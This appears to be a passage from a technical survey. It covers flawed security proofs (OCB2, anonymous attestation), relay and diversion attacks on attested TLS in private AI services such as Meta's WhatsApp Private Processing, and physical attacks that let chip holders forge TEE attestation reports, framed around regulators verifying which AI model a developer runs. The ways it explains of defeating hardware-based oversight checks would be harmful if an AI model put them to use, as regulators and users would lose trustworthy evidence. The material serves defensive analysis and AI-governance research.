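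XE takes slightly less computation than XEX, but it is safe only if nobody decrypts with it. Rogaway's theorem about using the two together assumes that nobody decrypts with XE and that no mask is used in both. The security proof for OCB2 relied on this theorem.

In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu noticed that OCB2 does not always meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem, though correct, does not apply to it. OCB2 uses XE for the last block of a message and XEX for the earlier ones. But the last position in a short message is an earlier position in a longer one, so the same mask can be used in both constructions when a receiver decrypts a ciphertext that an attacker has made.

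A better argument could not repair the gap in OCB2's proof, because the conclusion was false. Inoue and Minematsu found a forgery that needs only one encrypted message and always succeeds, although the chance of forgery was supposed to be negligible. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata, Minematsu and Poettering, 2019) then showed that an attacker could forge a valid encryption of any message they chose and recover the full contents of other people's encrypted messages. The attacks on confidentiality require the attacker to submit messages for decryption, so they don't help someone who only listens.

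The failure did not come from the block cipher, and the attacks do not apply to the earlier OCB1 or the later OCB3. The 2019 paper also proposes repairs to OCB2, with proofs. ISO withdrew OCB2 instead, and the 2020 edition of the standard specifies five methods, down from six in the 2009 edition.

In the case of OCB2, the proof itself was wrong. The definition of security was the usual one, the attacks violate it, and the model included everything the attacks needed. A reader could have found the error from the 2004 paper alone by checking every use of XE and XEX, in decryption as well as encryption, against the theorem's two conditions. Nobody published the result of such a check for fourteen years.

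A machine-checked proof would probably have exposed the problem at once, because a proof assistant requires its user to prove a theorem's conditions before applying it. Machine-checking the 2005 Wi-Fi proof would not have revealed the flaw that KRACK exploited, because the proof's model left out key installation.

### Direct anonymous attestation: insecure schemes that met the definition

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign attestations about the machine, called the *host*. If the chip signed everything with one key, every website that checked an attestation could recognise the machine, and websites could combine their records of it. An intermediary could vouch for the chip under a fresh name each time, but then the intermediary could identify the chip.

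*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) removed the need for this intermediary. An *issuer* first checks that the chip is genuine, then gives it a credential for the chip's secret key without learning the key. To attest, the chip and its host produce a zero-knowledge proof that they hold such a credential and that the secret key signed the message. The verifier learns that some genuine chip signed, but not which one.

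Users can also choose to be recognisable to a particular service. If a chip signs twice using the same label, called a *basename*, the verifier can tell that both came from the same chip, but signatures with different basenames cannot be linked. The Trusted Computing Group adopted the 2004 scheme for its TPM 1.2 standard, and Intel later used a variant to attest its SGX enclaves, an early kind of TEE.

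The scheme came with a proof, as did many of its more efficient successors. But it is difficult to define exactly what such a scheme should achieve. Outsiders must not be able to forge attestations, honest chips must stay anonymous, and nobody should be able to frame a chip by producing a signature that links to it. All of this must hold even when some participants are dishonest. If a definition omits one of these requirements, a scheme can satisfy the definition and still fail that requirement. In an extreme case, a scheme that let anyone attest without a chip could satisfy a definition that required only anonymity.

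Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2013), in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, found errors of this general kind in the real definitions, less extreme but serious enough that researchers could prove insecure protocols secure. They reported that the issues affected all the deployed and proposed schemes but were often easy to fix, and that the scheme the Trusted Computing Group was about to standardise had no valid security proof.

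They offered a new definition, but for a simpler setting in which the chip does all the work on the user's side. They thought extending it to the full setting only required refining who is trusted. Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016), in *Universally Composable Direct Anonymous Attestation*, thought the simpler definition left out too much. In practice the chip shares the work with its host, and the definition guarantees nothing if the host is corrupt. Their objection seems right, because a verifier asks for an attestation precisely when it does not already trust the host.

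Camenisch and colleagues' own definition treats the chip and the host as separate parties, either of which may be dishonest. It describes an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy service that issues and checks attestations. A real scheme counts as secure if no outside observer can tell it from that service. Cryptographers using this approach don't have to list every attack in advance, but they must still describe the imaginary service correctly. No existing scheme met the new definition, so the team adapted one that the TPM 2.0 standard supports and proved the result secure.

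In a second paper from 2016, on schemes that rest on a different mathematical assumption, the same three researchers also found flaws in several published proofs. They replaced these schemes with a new one that was as efficient as the best of them.

A TPM chip offers a fixed set of commands, so a proof about a scheme is of little use if those commands cannot carry it out safely. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reported that the TPM 2.0 commands for anonymous attestation did not allow a security proof, and that the published proofs were incorrect. The commands also let the host make the chip apply its secret key to values the host chose. This weakened security and undermined *forward anonymity*, the assurance that someone who later takes over a machine cannot recognise its earlier attestations.

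Other researchers had already proposed fixes, but these would have let a fraudulent chip reveal its identity or leak its key by hiding information in its signatures. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues proposed small changes to the existing commands that avoid both problems. They also proved that two families of schemes built on the revised commands are secure.

This flaw would have been the hardest of the three for an outsider to catch. A reader could have followed every line of a correct proof and still accepted an insecure scheme. An outsider can test a security definition by inventing an obviously bad scheme, such as one where anybody can attest, and seeing whether the definition rules it out. They can also check which parties the definition assumes are honest. A buyer of TPM 2.0 machines would also have needed to ask whether the proof covered the commands in the chip or an idealised scheme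 on paper.

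## Attested connections to private AI services

Private AI services promise that even the company running them cannot read users' messages. The company runs the AI model inside a TEE, and the user's device checks an attestation before it sends anything. In 2026 researchers showed that several of these services did not tie the attestation firmly enough to the encrypted connection. A device could check one machine and then send its data to another, even if no one had forged an attestation.

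### What Meta promises WhatsApp users

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. This makes it hard to offer AI features such as summaries of unread messages, because large models usually need more computing power than a phone has. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised in October 2026, explains the company's solution. The models run in TEEs on AMD processors, together with Nvidia graphics processors that have similar protections. The user's phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The phone sends the messages only after it has checked the signature on the attestation report against AMD's certificates and the measurements against a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare.

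Meta discloses some limits to this promise. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query of up to 100 characters. The query leaves the TEE in plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Users can see these queries and turn web search off. Meta also offers eligible researchers the program files but keeps the models and their standing instructions private, so outsiders can examine only part of what determines an answer.

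The rest of the promise depends on the phone being connected to the same machine that the report describes.

### How attested TLS joins a report to a connection

Attested TLS adds an attestation to TLS. When a client, such as a phone, connects to a server using TLS 1.3, the two exchange public values. From these, both can calculate a *shared secret* that an eavesdropper cannot work out. They then derive keys from it:

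handshake key = KDF(shared secret, the first message from each side)

application key = KDF(shared secret, the whole handshake up to the server's last message)

The handshake key protects the rest of the set-up, and the application key protects the user's data. Before switching to the application key, the server sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key. For an ordinary website, a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a named site, whereas attested TLS uses a chip's report as evidence that the key belongs to a program in a TEE.

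Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on their combined private data, is a well-documented example. Its developers, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the steps:

1. The client chooses a 64-byte random nonce and includes it in its first message.
2. The server program, inside the TEE, creates a new key pair for this connection.
3. The program hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks the chip for a report. The chip places the hash in a field called report_data and signs the whole report.
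4. The program puts the report in its certificate and sends it to the client.
5. The client recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the report. It then makes the usual checks on the signature and the measurements.

The field therefore contains

report_data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

where SHA3-512 is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

The chip's signature on the report binds together the measurements, the public key and the nonce. The report contains neither the shared secret nor any key derived from it, so it is linked to the connection only through the public key, whose matching private key signs the handshake. This link is reliable only while nobody outside the TEE has the private key. If someone else obtains it, every check can still pass, but the client can no longer tell who is at the other end.

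### A genuine server, but the wrong one

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (AsiaCCS 2026), Sardar, Moustafa and Aura analysed two designs for attested TLS. Intel's RA-TLS creates the attestation report before the handshake begins. The other, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), creates it during the handshake and adds freshness.

Both designs replace the usual certificate with an attestation report. An ordinary certificate identifies the server, but many machines can produce a valid report for the same software. Sardar and colleagues found what they call a *diversion attack*, in which an attacker redirects a connection to any server in the world that runs the approved software in a TEE. The report lacks the server's name, much as a message in the Needham–Schroeder protocol lacked its sender's name until Lowe corrected it.

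Many users have reason to care which TEE they reach, because TEEs are not all equally secure. Sardar and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromised a single TEE could use it against every attested TLS connection, because clients would accept it in place of any other. An attacker with physical access to a chip has more ways to compromise it, so it also matters who controls the building that houses the machine.

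Location can matter for legal reasons too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) notes that supporters of a "sovereign" European cloud see TEEs as a key technology. A customer who chose a European data centre for its legal protections would lose them if the connection ended elsewhere.

One remedy is to keep an ordinary certificate alongside the attestation report, and another is to accept reports only from listed chips. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which should limit diversion to those machines. Most clients have no such list, and participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a client would learn which chip identifiers are legitimate.

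### Seven bindings, three goals

Sardar then worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet on a second study, for the ESORICS conference in September 2026. It concerned *relay attacks*, in which a client accepts a report from one machine while sharing its encryption keys with another. They began with a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion, and used ProVerif to test seven possible bindings. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list them together with the products and drafts that use them:

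| Values in the signed report | Where the design appears |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, earlier design |
| Client's attestation nonce | No example listed |
| Early exporter | No example listed |
| Server's public key | No example listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No example listed |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI; Contrast, from Edgeless Systems; a Confidential Computing Consortium project; Meta's updated design |
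| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of the IETF draft |

Every TLS client sends a random number called the TLS nonce. The attestation nonce is a separate random number for the attestation report. The early exporter is a value that both sides calculate from the client's first message. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body that promotes TEEs.

The study asked whether each binding tied the report to three values:

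- **G1:** the shared secret
- **G2:** the client's handshake key
- **G3:** the client's application key

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) states the requirement for each value as a condition on every report *ev*. If the client accepts *ev* on a connection where the value is *s*, and the attested server produced *ev* on a connection where the value is *t*, then *s* must equal *t*. This condition is close to Lowe's idea of agreement.

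The researchers proved that G3 implies G2 and G2 implies G1, so a design that fails G1 fails all three. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, March 2026) reported that every binding the researchers had analysed failed G1.

None of the bindings includes the shared secret, which is their common problem. Although TLS itself produces the early exporter, its value depends only on the client's first message, which anyone on the network can normally read. The public key provides some protection, but only while the private key stays secret.

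The result does not rely on any weakness in the encryption or hash functions. The model covers only TLS 1.3 connections that use the ordinary key exchange and authenticate only the server. The result is unlikely to be a false attack reported by ProVerif, because Cocos AI confirmed the problem in its own design and other IETF participants reproduced the findings, some with their own formal models and a working demonstration.

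A regulator who receives a valid report over such a connection therefore cannot conclude that users' data, or the regulator's own test questions, reach the attested TEE. Sardar and colleagues argue more broadly that an attestation describes an AI agent's technical state, but governing the agent also requires knowing who is responsible for it and whether anyone can intervene.

### Partial and fuller repairs

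The researchers proposed a modified handshake in which the server's signature also covers a value that ties the report to the connection. This achieves G2 but not G3. The handshake key that G2 covers encrypts only the client's final set-up message, while the application key encrypts the user's private data. The Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Защищенные чаты WhatsApp и скрытая подмена серверов*, describes the repair as partial because it confirms the right server early in the connection but cannot guarantee that later data goes to the same server.

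Sardar believes, but does not claim to have proved, that attestation during the handshake cannot achieve G3 without breaking other properties of TLS. The problem is that the server must send its report before the application key exists.

*Post-handshake attestation* avoids this by producing the report after the handshake, when both sides have all the keys and the report can include a value that depends on them. However, the encrypted connection opens before the client has checked the server, so the client must hold back private data until that check is done. Post-handshake attestation also suits long connections, because the client needs new reports from time to time. The system then already needs a way to request reports after the handshake, and a separate mechanism inside the handshake adds little.

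### Does someone have to steal a key first?

Miladinovic and colleagues accept the findings but stress a condition. With the binding that Cocos AI uses, a relay attack requires someone to extract the server's private key from the TEE, and TEEs are designed to prevent exactly that. The key also lasts for only one connection. If it never leaves the TEE, they write, the protocol is secure. The title of the public entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, also refers to extracted keys. (CVE is the standard catalogue of known security flaws.)

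The brief SC Media report omits this important condition, which does not apply to every design in the study. An attestation report that contains only the client's nonce is not tied to any server key, so a relay attack does not require a stolen key. The reply is valid for Cocos AI's binding but would not have been valid for the TLS-nonce design that Sardar attributed to Meta in April 2026.

Even for Cocos AI, the condition could fail without an attack on the chip. Sardar and colleagues observe that ordinary software inside the TEE usually generates the TLS key. That software might use poor random numbers, or a copied virtual machine might generate the same key twice. The chip signs whatever value the program supplies, so a valid report cannot show that the key was unpredictable or that only the TEE holds it. As an example, Sardar and colleagues cite AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently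 random numbers while indicating success, though they do not claim that this affected any attested TLS product.

The TEE itself can also be attacked. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at a 2027 security conference, shows how privileged software can recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026), a post on Google Cloud's security forum, identifies the same weak point as the Cocos AI developers.

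Ordinary TLS also fails when someone steals a server's private key, but attested TLS could do better. If the report covered the shared secret, a thief with the TLS key would also need a report for their own connection, which an honest program in a TEE would not request. This stronger binding helps mainly when the key leaks and the rest of the TEE remains secure, because an attacker who can read everything in a TEE's memory can read the user's messages there without relaying anything.

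In their reply, Miladinovic and colleagues say that a system should not depend entirely on one assumption. They plan to adopt the researchers' binding, explore post-handshake attestation and carry out their own formal analysis.

### Is only one construction at fault?

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines claiming that the core trust mechanism of confidential computing, the industry's name for the use of TEEs, is broken. He argues that the fault is in one way of attaching a report to a connection, and that the research leaves both the hardware and remote attestation intact. This fairly describes the ESORICS study, which assumed that the chip's signing key was safe.

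Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells an alternative. Anjuna's method attests each TEE first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and then uses that secret to set up the connection. He says this makes diversion impossible, because an impostor could not pass attestation and would never receive the secret.

That claim is too strong as he states it. In a diversion attack, the other machine may be a genuine TEE running identical software, so it could pass attestation unless someone also checks its identity. The method also needs a safe way to deliver the secret to the TEE that produced the report. This again requires binding a report to a channel, though at an earlier stage and perhaps in a setting the operator controls better. If the secret leaks from one TEE, anyone who holds it can authenticate without attesting.

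### A proof that nobody can forge the evidence

A year before the ESORICS study, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) published *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, which contains what they believe is the first machine-checked proof that attestation is secure against forgery. SSProve is a library for cryptographic proofs.

The proof compares a real system with an ideal one. In the real system, the verifier accepts a report if its signature passes the usual mathematical check. In the ideal system, the verifier has a record of everything the attester has signed and accepts nothing else. An attacker's *advantage* is the difference between the probabilities that the attacker gives a particular answer when facing each system. If this is zero for every attacker, nobody can tell the systems apart. The main reduction states:

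advantage against attestation ≤ advantage against the signature scheme

So forging an attestation is at least as hard as forging a signature. Zain and colleagues also prove that the right-hand side is zero for the protocol as a whole, but this proof uses only the fact that genuine signatures pass the check. They could not prove the same for the separate signing and checking operations, where an attacker might submit their own signature, because, they explain, SSProve would require a property that no actual signature scheme can have. The model also assumes that the attested machine's state never changes.

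The relay result is consistent with this proof, because the proof's model includes a machine state, a challenge and a signature, but no connection or user data. In a relay attack, a genuine TEE signs the report in response to the client's own challenge, so the ideal verifier would accept it too.

A formal analysis of attested TLS can miss the relay flaw if it tests a different property. Sardar's AsiaCCS study covered the IETF draft and found diversion, but Sardar and colleagues acknowledge that it could not find the relay flaw. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar had presented attestation during the handshake as offering high security.

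### The reviews of Meta's system, and Meta's position

Two security companies reviewed Private Processing in 2025. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days on its review, which included attested TLS. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records 12 weeks of work and 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two flaws in WhatsApp's use of attestation. The system loaded some configuration after the chip had taken its measurement, so an insider could have changed what the program did without invalidating the attestation report. Gloria Z warns about such gaps in measurement. The client also trusted the firmware's own statement about its security updates, when it should have checked AMD's signed certificate.

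Another finding was similar to the relay problem. Meta's reports contained no value chosen by the client, so an attacker who once obtained a report and its private key could have used them indefinitely. Meta responded by adding the client's TLS nonce, which, according to Trail of Bits, ties each attestation to a specific connection. The nonce ties the report to a specific request, but it does not identify who holds the keys at the other end. Sardar also disputes that it proves the report is fresh, arguing that freshness requires a separate attestation nonce.

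Trail of Bits did not find the relay flaw, and one of its reviewers told Sardar that the team had used no formal methods. In its April 2026 article, published a month after Sardar's announcement, the company recommends attesting over a value that depends on the handshake transcript and cites an IETF draft for post-handshake attestation as an example. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and chose to leave the other eight unresolved, all of them of low or informational severity.

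The October 2026 white paper is the closest Meta has come to a public reply on relay attacks. It specifies that the signed report covers the server's public key and the client's nonce. Meta describes the check on the public key as "binding the report to the session". According to the ESORICS analysis, that binding depends on the private key staying secret.

Meta considers the possibility that an attacker steals the key and tricks clients into connecting to a machine outside any TEE. Its listed defence is the nonce, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report with an old key but does not help if a new connection's key leaks during setup. Meta creates a new certificate for each request, which leaves an attacker little time to use a stolen key. Its relay and anonymous credentials also make it harder to single out a particular user. These measures reduce the risk but do not achieve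 G1. In September, Sardar and colleagues listed Meta's system and Contrast as the implementations that were still vulnerable.

### Disclosure, withdrawals and the IETF

The affected organisations responded at different speeds, as the timeline compiled by Sardar and colleagues shows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Researchers disclose the flaw to the first vendor |
| 11 January 2026 | Researchers inform the IETF |
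| 27 February | Cocos AI publicly acknowledges the relay attacks |
| 26 March | CVE-2026-33697 appears, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10 |
| 22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable code goes into an archive |
| 23 July | The authors of the IETF draft withdraw it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast |
| 16 August | Cocos AI publishes two further advisories, both critical |
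| 3–4 September | Privasys, another vendor, publishes five advisories and moves two of its software libraries to post-handshake attestation |

The original flaw affected Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. Antipov reports no known attacks on real systems. The severity score reflects the serious consequences of an attack, but also its complexity and the need for local access.

By September, Sardar and colleagues had counted 14 published entries about attestation during the handshake, but these describe fewer than 14 separate flaws. Three record the original Cocos AI flaw in different databases, and five describe the same missing link in different Privasys components. The count also includes other kinds of mistake. One of the critical Cocos AI advisories concerns software that could accept a report with an empty report_data field, and a critical Contrast advisory concerns substituted software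 images. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) and *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) added two critical entries for Privasys software.

An IETF working group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) is now responsible for attested TLS. According to Sardar, it is the first IETF group to have formal analysis in its charter. One of the competing drafts before the group is a successor to the withdrawn draft. It still attests during the handshake, but it uses a new binding and adds an option to attest again afterwards. Sardar and colleagues say that the new binding still contains no shared secret. They add that attesting again after the handshake might prevent relay attacks, but would make attestation during the handshake unnecessary.

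The main alternative attests only after the handshake. Sardar co-authored it, so he is not a neutral judge between the two. His April slides list no known attacks on it, but that is weaker than a proof. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, his abstract for a talk covering both studies, describes the formal analysis of the alternative as still under way.

As of September 2026, both proposals were Internet-Drafts, which the IETF treats as work in progress. The document in which Sardar and colleagues urge developers to abandon attestation during the handshake was also an Internet-Draft. Their recommendation rests on their own authority and evidence and is not an IETF decision.

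## The chip maker's signature and physical access to the chip

A report can belong to the right connection and still be false if someone other than the chip holds the signing key. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to current server chips could defeat their protections and, in some cases, sign false reports. The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a company that rents a server in a guarded building, but it is a problem for AI oversight, where the company under inspection may own the machines.

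### From the root key to the report

A verifier checks a hardware attestation by following a chain of signatures:

maker's root key → certificate for the chip's key → attestation key → signed report

The chip derives its attestation key from a secret in its own hardware. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the maker can certify this key because it knows either the key or the secret behind it. Intel runs an online service that supplies the certificates for its chips' keys. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative key, derived from a seed that AMD holds for each provider, so that an attestation report also shows which provider it came from. Nvidia's graphics processors have a separate certificate chain, which anyone verifying an AI service must also check.

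The verifier relies on different people at different points in the chain, although one company often fills several of these roles:

| Who | What the verifier relies on them to do |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Isolate protected programs and keep the keys out of reach |
| Factory | Give each chip its secret without letting anyone copy it |
| Firmware author | Measure the software correctly and report the firmware's true version |
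| System manufacturer | Switch on the chip's protections before the machine ships |
| Key service | Certify only genuine chips and publish a list of keys that are no longer valid |
| Whoever holds the machine | Leave the hardware alone and keep others away from it |

A verifier who trusts Intel also depends on the system manufacturer, which may not be Intel. In August 2024 a researcher announced the extraction of a root key for Intel's SGX. Intel (2024) replied that the test machines lacked recent fixes and a write protection that system manufacturers are supposed to apply at the end of production.

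The maker has the most power in this chain. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. A maker that did this in a commercial setting would risk its business, but in a treaty between rival states, a government might pressure the maker to do it. Gloria Z doubts that the parties would accept a system that relied only on makers in one country.

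### Forged reports that passed every check

Sakurai cites TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both disclosed in 2025, as practical attacks by people with physical access to a machine. Such attackers can read data that the TEE should hide from them. On Intel's chips, they can also obtain the attestation key and use it to sign a report about software that the chip never loaded. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that their attack also breaks Nvidia's attestation, because Nvidia relies on the main processor's protected virtual machine.

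The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key. In a post to its customers, Intel said it had updated its revocation lists, which identify the keys that verifiers should reject. It asked customers to use a list dated after 9 November 2025. A sample verification tool that came with the bot used an older saved list, so it would still accept the fakes.

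Revocation worked here because the researchers told Intel what they had done. A company that had secretly taken a key from one of its own chips would not tell Intel, and the reports it signed with that key would pass every check, even against the latest revocation list.

### What the makers leave out

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement dated 28 October, states that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. On the same day, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced that AMD planned no mitigations, for the same reason. A technical paper from Intel (2026) sets out which protections customers should expect for the contents of memory:

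| Protection against | Software attacks | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data | Yes | Partial |
| Alteration of data | Yes | None, or partial in the stronger of two modes |
| Replay of old data | Yes | None |

So the makers acknowledge the limit. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes the objection that physical access is exactly what these enclaves are supposed to protect against.

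Who is right depends on the customer. Gloria Z says the original aim was to keep out system administrators and others who attack through software, while locked cages and cameras deterred physical tampering. That suits a bank renting servers from a large cloud provider. But according to an essay on Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, Intel designed SGX for desktop copy protection, where the attacker is the machine's owner. Sakurai adds that the consumer version of SGX resisted the kind of attack published in 2025, and that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Better protection against an owner is therefore possible if slower performance is acceptable, but Sakurai thinks that waiting for new hardware that provides it is unrealistic in 2026.

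Chip makers sometimes fix flaws that fall outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that requires physical access. AMD issued fixes but presented them as an extra layer of defence, so a regulator could not count on the company to fix the next such flaw.

Now suppose a regulator wants to know which model an AI developer is running in the developer's own data centre. The developer has a reason to cheat, employs the guards, and can spend as long as it likes alone with the chips. A valid report then supports only the weaker conclusion that either this chip loaded software with hash h or someone has obtained a key that lets them sign a report to that effect.

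Such a report can still expose an honest mistake, such as an engineer deploying the wrong build, and it makes cheating harder for staff who have only software access. It provides much weaker assurance when a developer has decided to deceive the regulator and can afford a laboratory.

### Intel's list of what to trust, with start-up included

The makers' account has other gaps besides physical access. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues analysed two designs that protect whole virtual machines, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA, in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*. Earlier studies had considered only the attestation protocol. Sardar and colleagues also specified provisioning, when the chip receives its keys, and initialisation, when the protected system starts up.

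Integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed for the trusted computing base that Intel claimed once the model included start-up. They failed in the model even when everything on Intel's list behaved correctly, so users also depend on something not on the list. The earlier models could not have revealed this, just as the 2005 Wi-Fi proof could not have revealed KRACK.

A violation in a model does not demonstrate an attack on a product. Two of the researchers work for Arm, which competes with Intel and designed the other system in the study. But the team published its models for others to check, and reports that others, including a group at Intel, are using them for further analysis.

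Regulators usually get the list of what is in the trusted computing base from the chip maker's own documents, and that list can be wrong. Intel's was, so an inspector who checked every item on it would still not have checked the right set of items.

### Endorsement by whoever holds the machine

Since a hardware fix will take time, several proposals try to establish where a chip is and who controls it. An ordinary report does not include this, so an attacker could present a machine on their own workbench as one in a guarded data centre.

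Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, uses the unique identifier that each chip already has:

1. The organisation that holds the machine reads the chip's identifier from the maker's certificate or from a genuine report.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. The verifier makes the usual checks on the attestation, then compares the identifier there with the one in the organisation's certificate.

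If the two match, the verifier concludes that the organisation manages the machine. A key stolen from another machine does not help the attacker, because the maker's certificate ties it to that machine's identifier. In Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm designs, though Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware existed.

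The verifier now has to trust the organisation as well as the maker. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and its threat model does not cover mismanagement or hardware tampered with before delivery. This is reasonable when a cloud provider endorses machines that its customers use. But when an AI developer under inspection endorses its own machines, the certificate is only the developer's promise that it has not tampered with them. TEE Anchor could help a regulator if the developer rents its chips from a company that the regulator trusts more than it trusts the developer.

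Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. They warn that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer, who need not be the owner. The format does not specify whose signatures to accept, so a regulator would have to decide.

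These statements can also become outdated. Bronk and colleagues provide no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, so a verifier may accept it until it expires. They recommend short validity periods, but Intel's own tool defaults to five years. They also recommend a factory reset when a machine changes owner, which gives the machine a new identifier that doesn't match the old endorsement. TEE Anchor does let the organisation revoke a certificate, for example after selling a machine, but again the organisation has to be willing.

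### Sending someone to look

The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies less on the holder's word. Its members keep a shared, signed registry that links chip identifiers to physical locations. According to Sakurai, members may witness a machine's registration in person and fit tamper-evident radio tags, and each new entry needs a majority vote. Sakurai lists the cost as a disadvantage compared with TEE Anchor. The extra cost may well be justified for a regulator, because the evidence comes from people who do not work for the developer.

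Here the regulator has to trust the witnesses and a majority of the members. A visit shows only where the chip was on that day. It cannot rule out that someone extracted a key before the inspectors arrived, and Gloria Z lists advance access to data centres among the abilities of a state trying to evade a treaty. The tags and continuing surveillance help after the visit, provided that someone independent monitors them.

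### Can outsiders audit the chip itself?

Even perfect guards could not ensure that the maker built the chip as described. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem in using TEEs for AI governance. Outsiders can check software through a reproducible build, but a buyer has no comparable way to check a finished processor. Its design, supply chain and manufacture are mostly hidden from the people who depend on it. A regulator could send an auditor into the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

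Gloria Z favors open silicon, meaning chip designs that anyone may examine. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security components, and some are used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Outsiders can search an open design for errors and back doors before anyone relies on it, but they still need evidence that the factory made that design and added nothing to it.

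They also need to know where the chip's key came from. One option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny accidental manufacturing variations, so nobody has to create a key and install it. Another is to require signatures from several independent parties, so no maker can forge a report alone. Gloria Z treats open designs as achievable with enough money and will, but lists trust in the makers' keys as a problem with no settled solution.

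Open designs alone would not stop the holder of a machine from attacking it. Gloria Z is fairly optimistic that years of testing by friendly attackers will reduce this problem too, and calls the security issues "numerous and fixable". That may be right over a decade, but it does not help a regulator who has to decide what to accept from the chips developers own now.

### The signature schemes underneath

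The makers' certificates and all the endorsements added to them are digital signatures. A key stolen from one chip lets the thief impersonate that chip. Someone who could forge the maker's own signature could certify chips that do not exist, and guards and radio tags would not prevent this.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that these systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory, which refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

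Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses, which have always existed, while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods. They support replacing the affected cryptography with the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They see no immediate threat to the public, and UK officials had already said the same.

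Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, compares two specialists' readings of the NSA's advisory and concludes that the advisory's public wording does not settle which algorithms are at risk. The later statement from Anthropic and OpenAI does not settle this either, because it names no algorithms.

Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands* specifies the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) for SGX and TDX attestation. Intel's draft format for ownership endorsements, dated July 2026, requires a version of ECDSA. ECDSA is not a post-quantum scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether their findings affect it.

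Other parts of the system have begun moving to post-quantum signatures. Intel (2026) describes the authentication of its microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, as post-quantum ready. This helps a chip reject fake microcode, but signing attestation reports is a separate function. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. An AI developer cannot complete this migration for attestation on its own, because its chips' reports use whatever signature scheme the chip maker supports.

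Changing the scheme once may not be enough. HAWK, which an AI-found attack weakened in July, was itself a post-quantum candidate, though not one of the standards. Hurst advises organisations to make sure they can change algorithms again without an outage, and points out that some government equipment has to run for decades.

If a signature scheme fails, old reports that regulators have kept as evidence also become doubtful. Anyone able to exploit a failure in 2030, for example, could forge a report dated 2026. An auditor could not detect the forgery by checking the signature, and would need separate evidence that a report existed before the scheme failed.

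## Safety tests and guardrails run inside attested hardware

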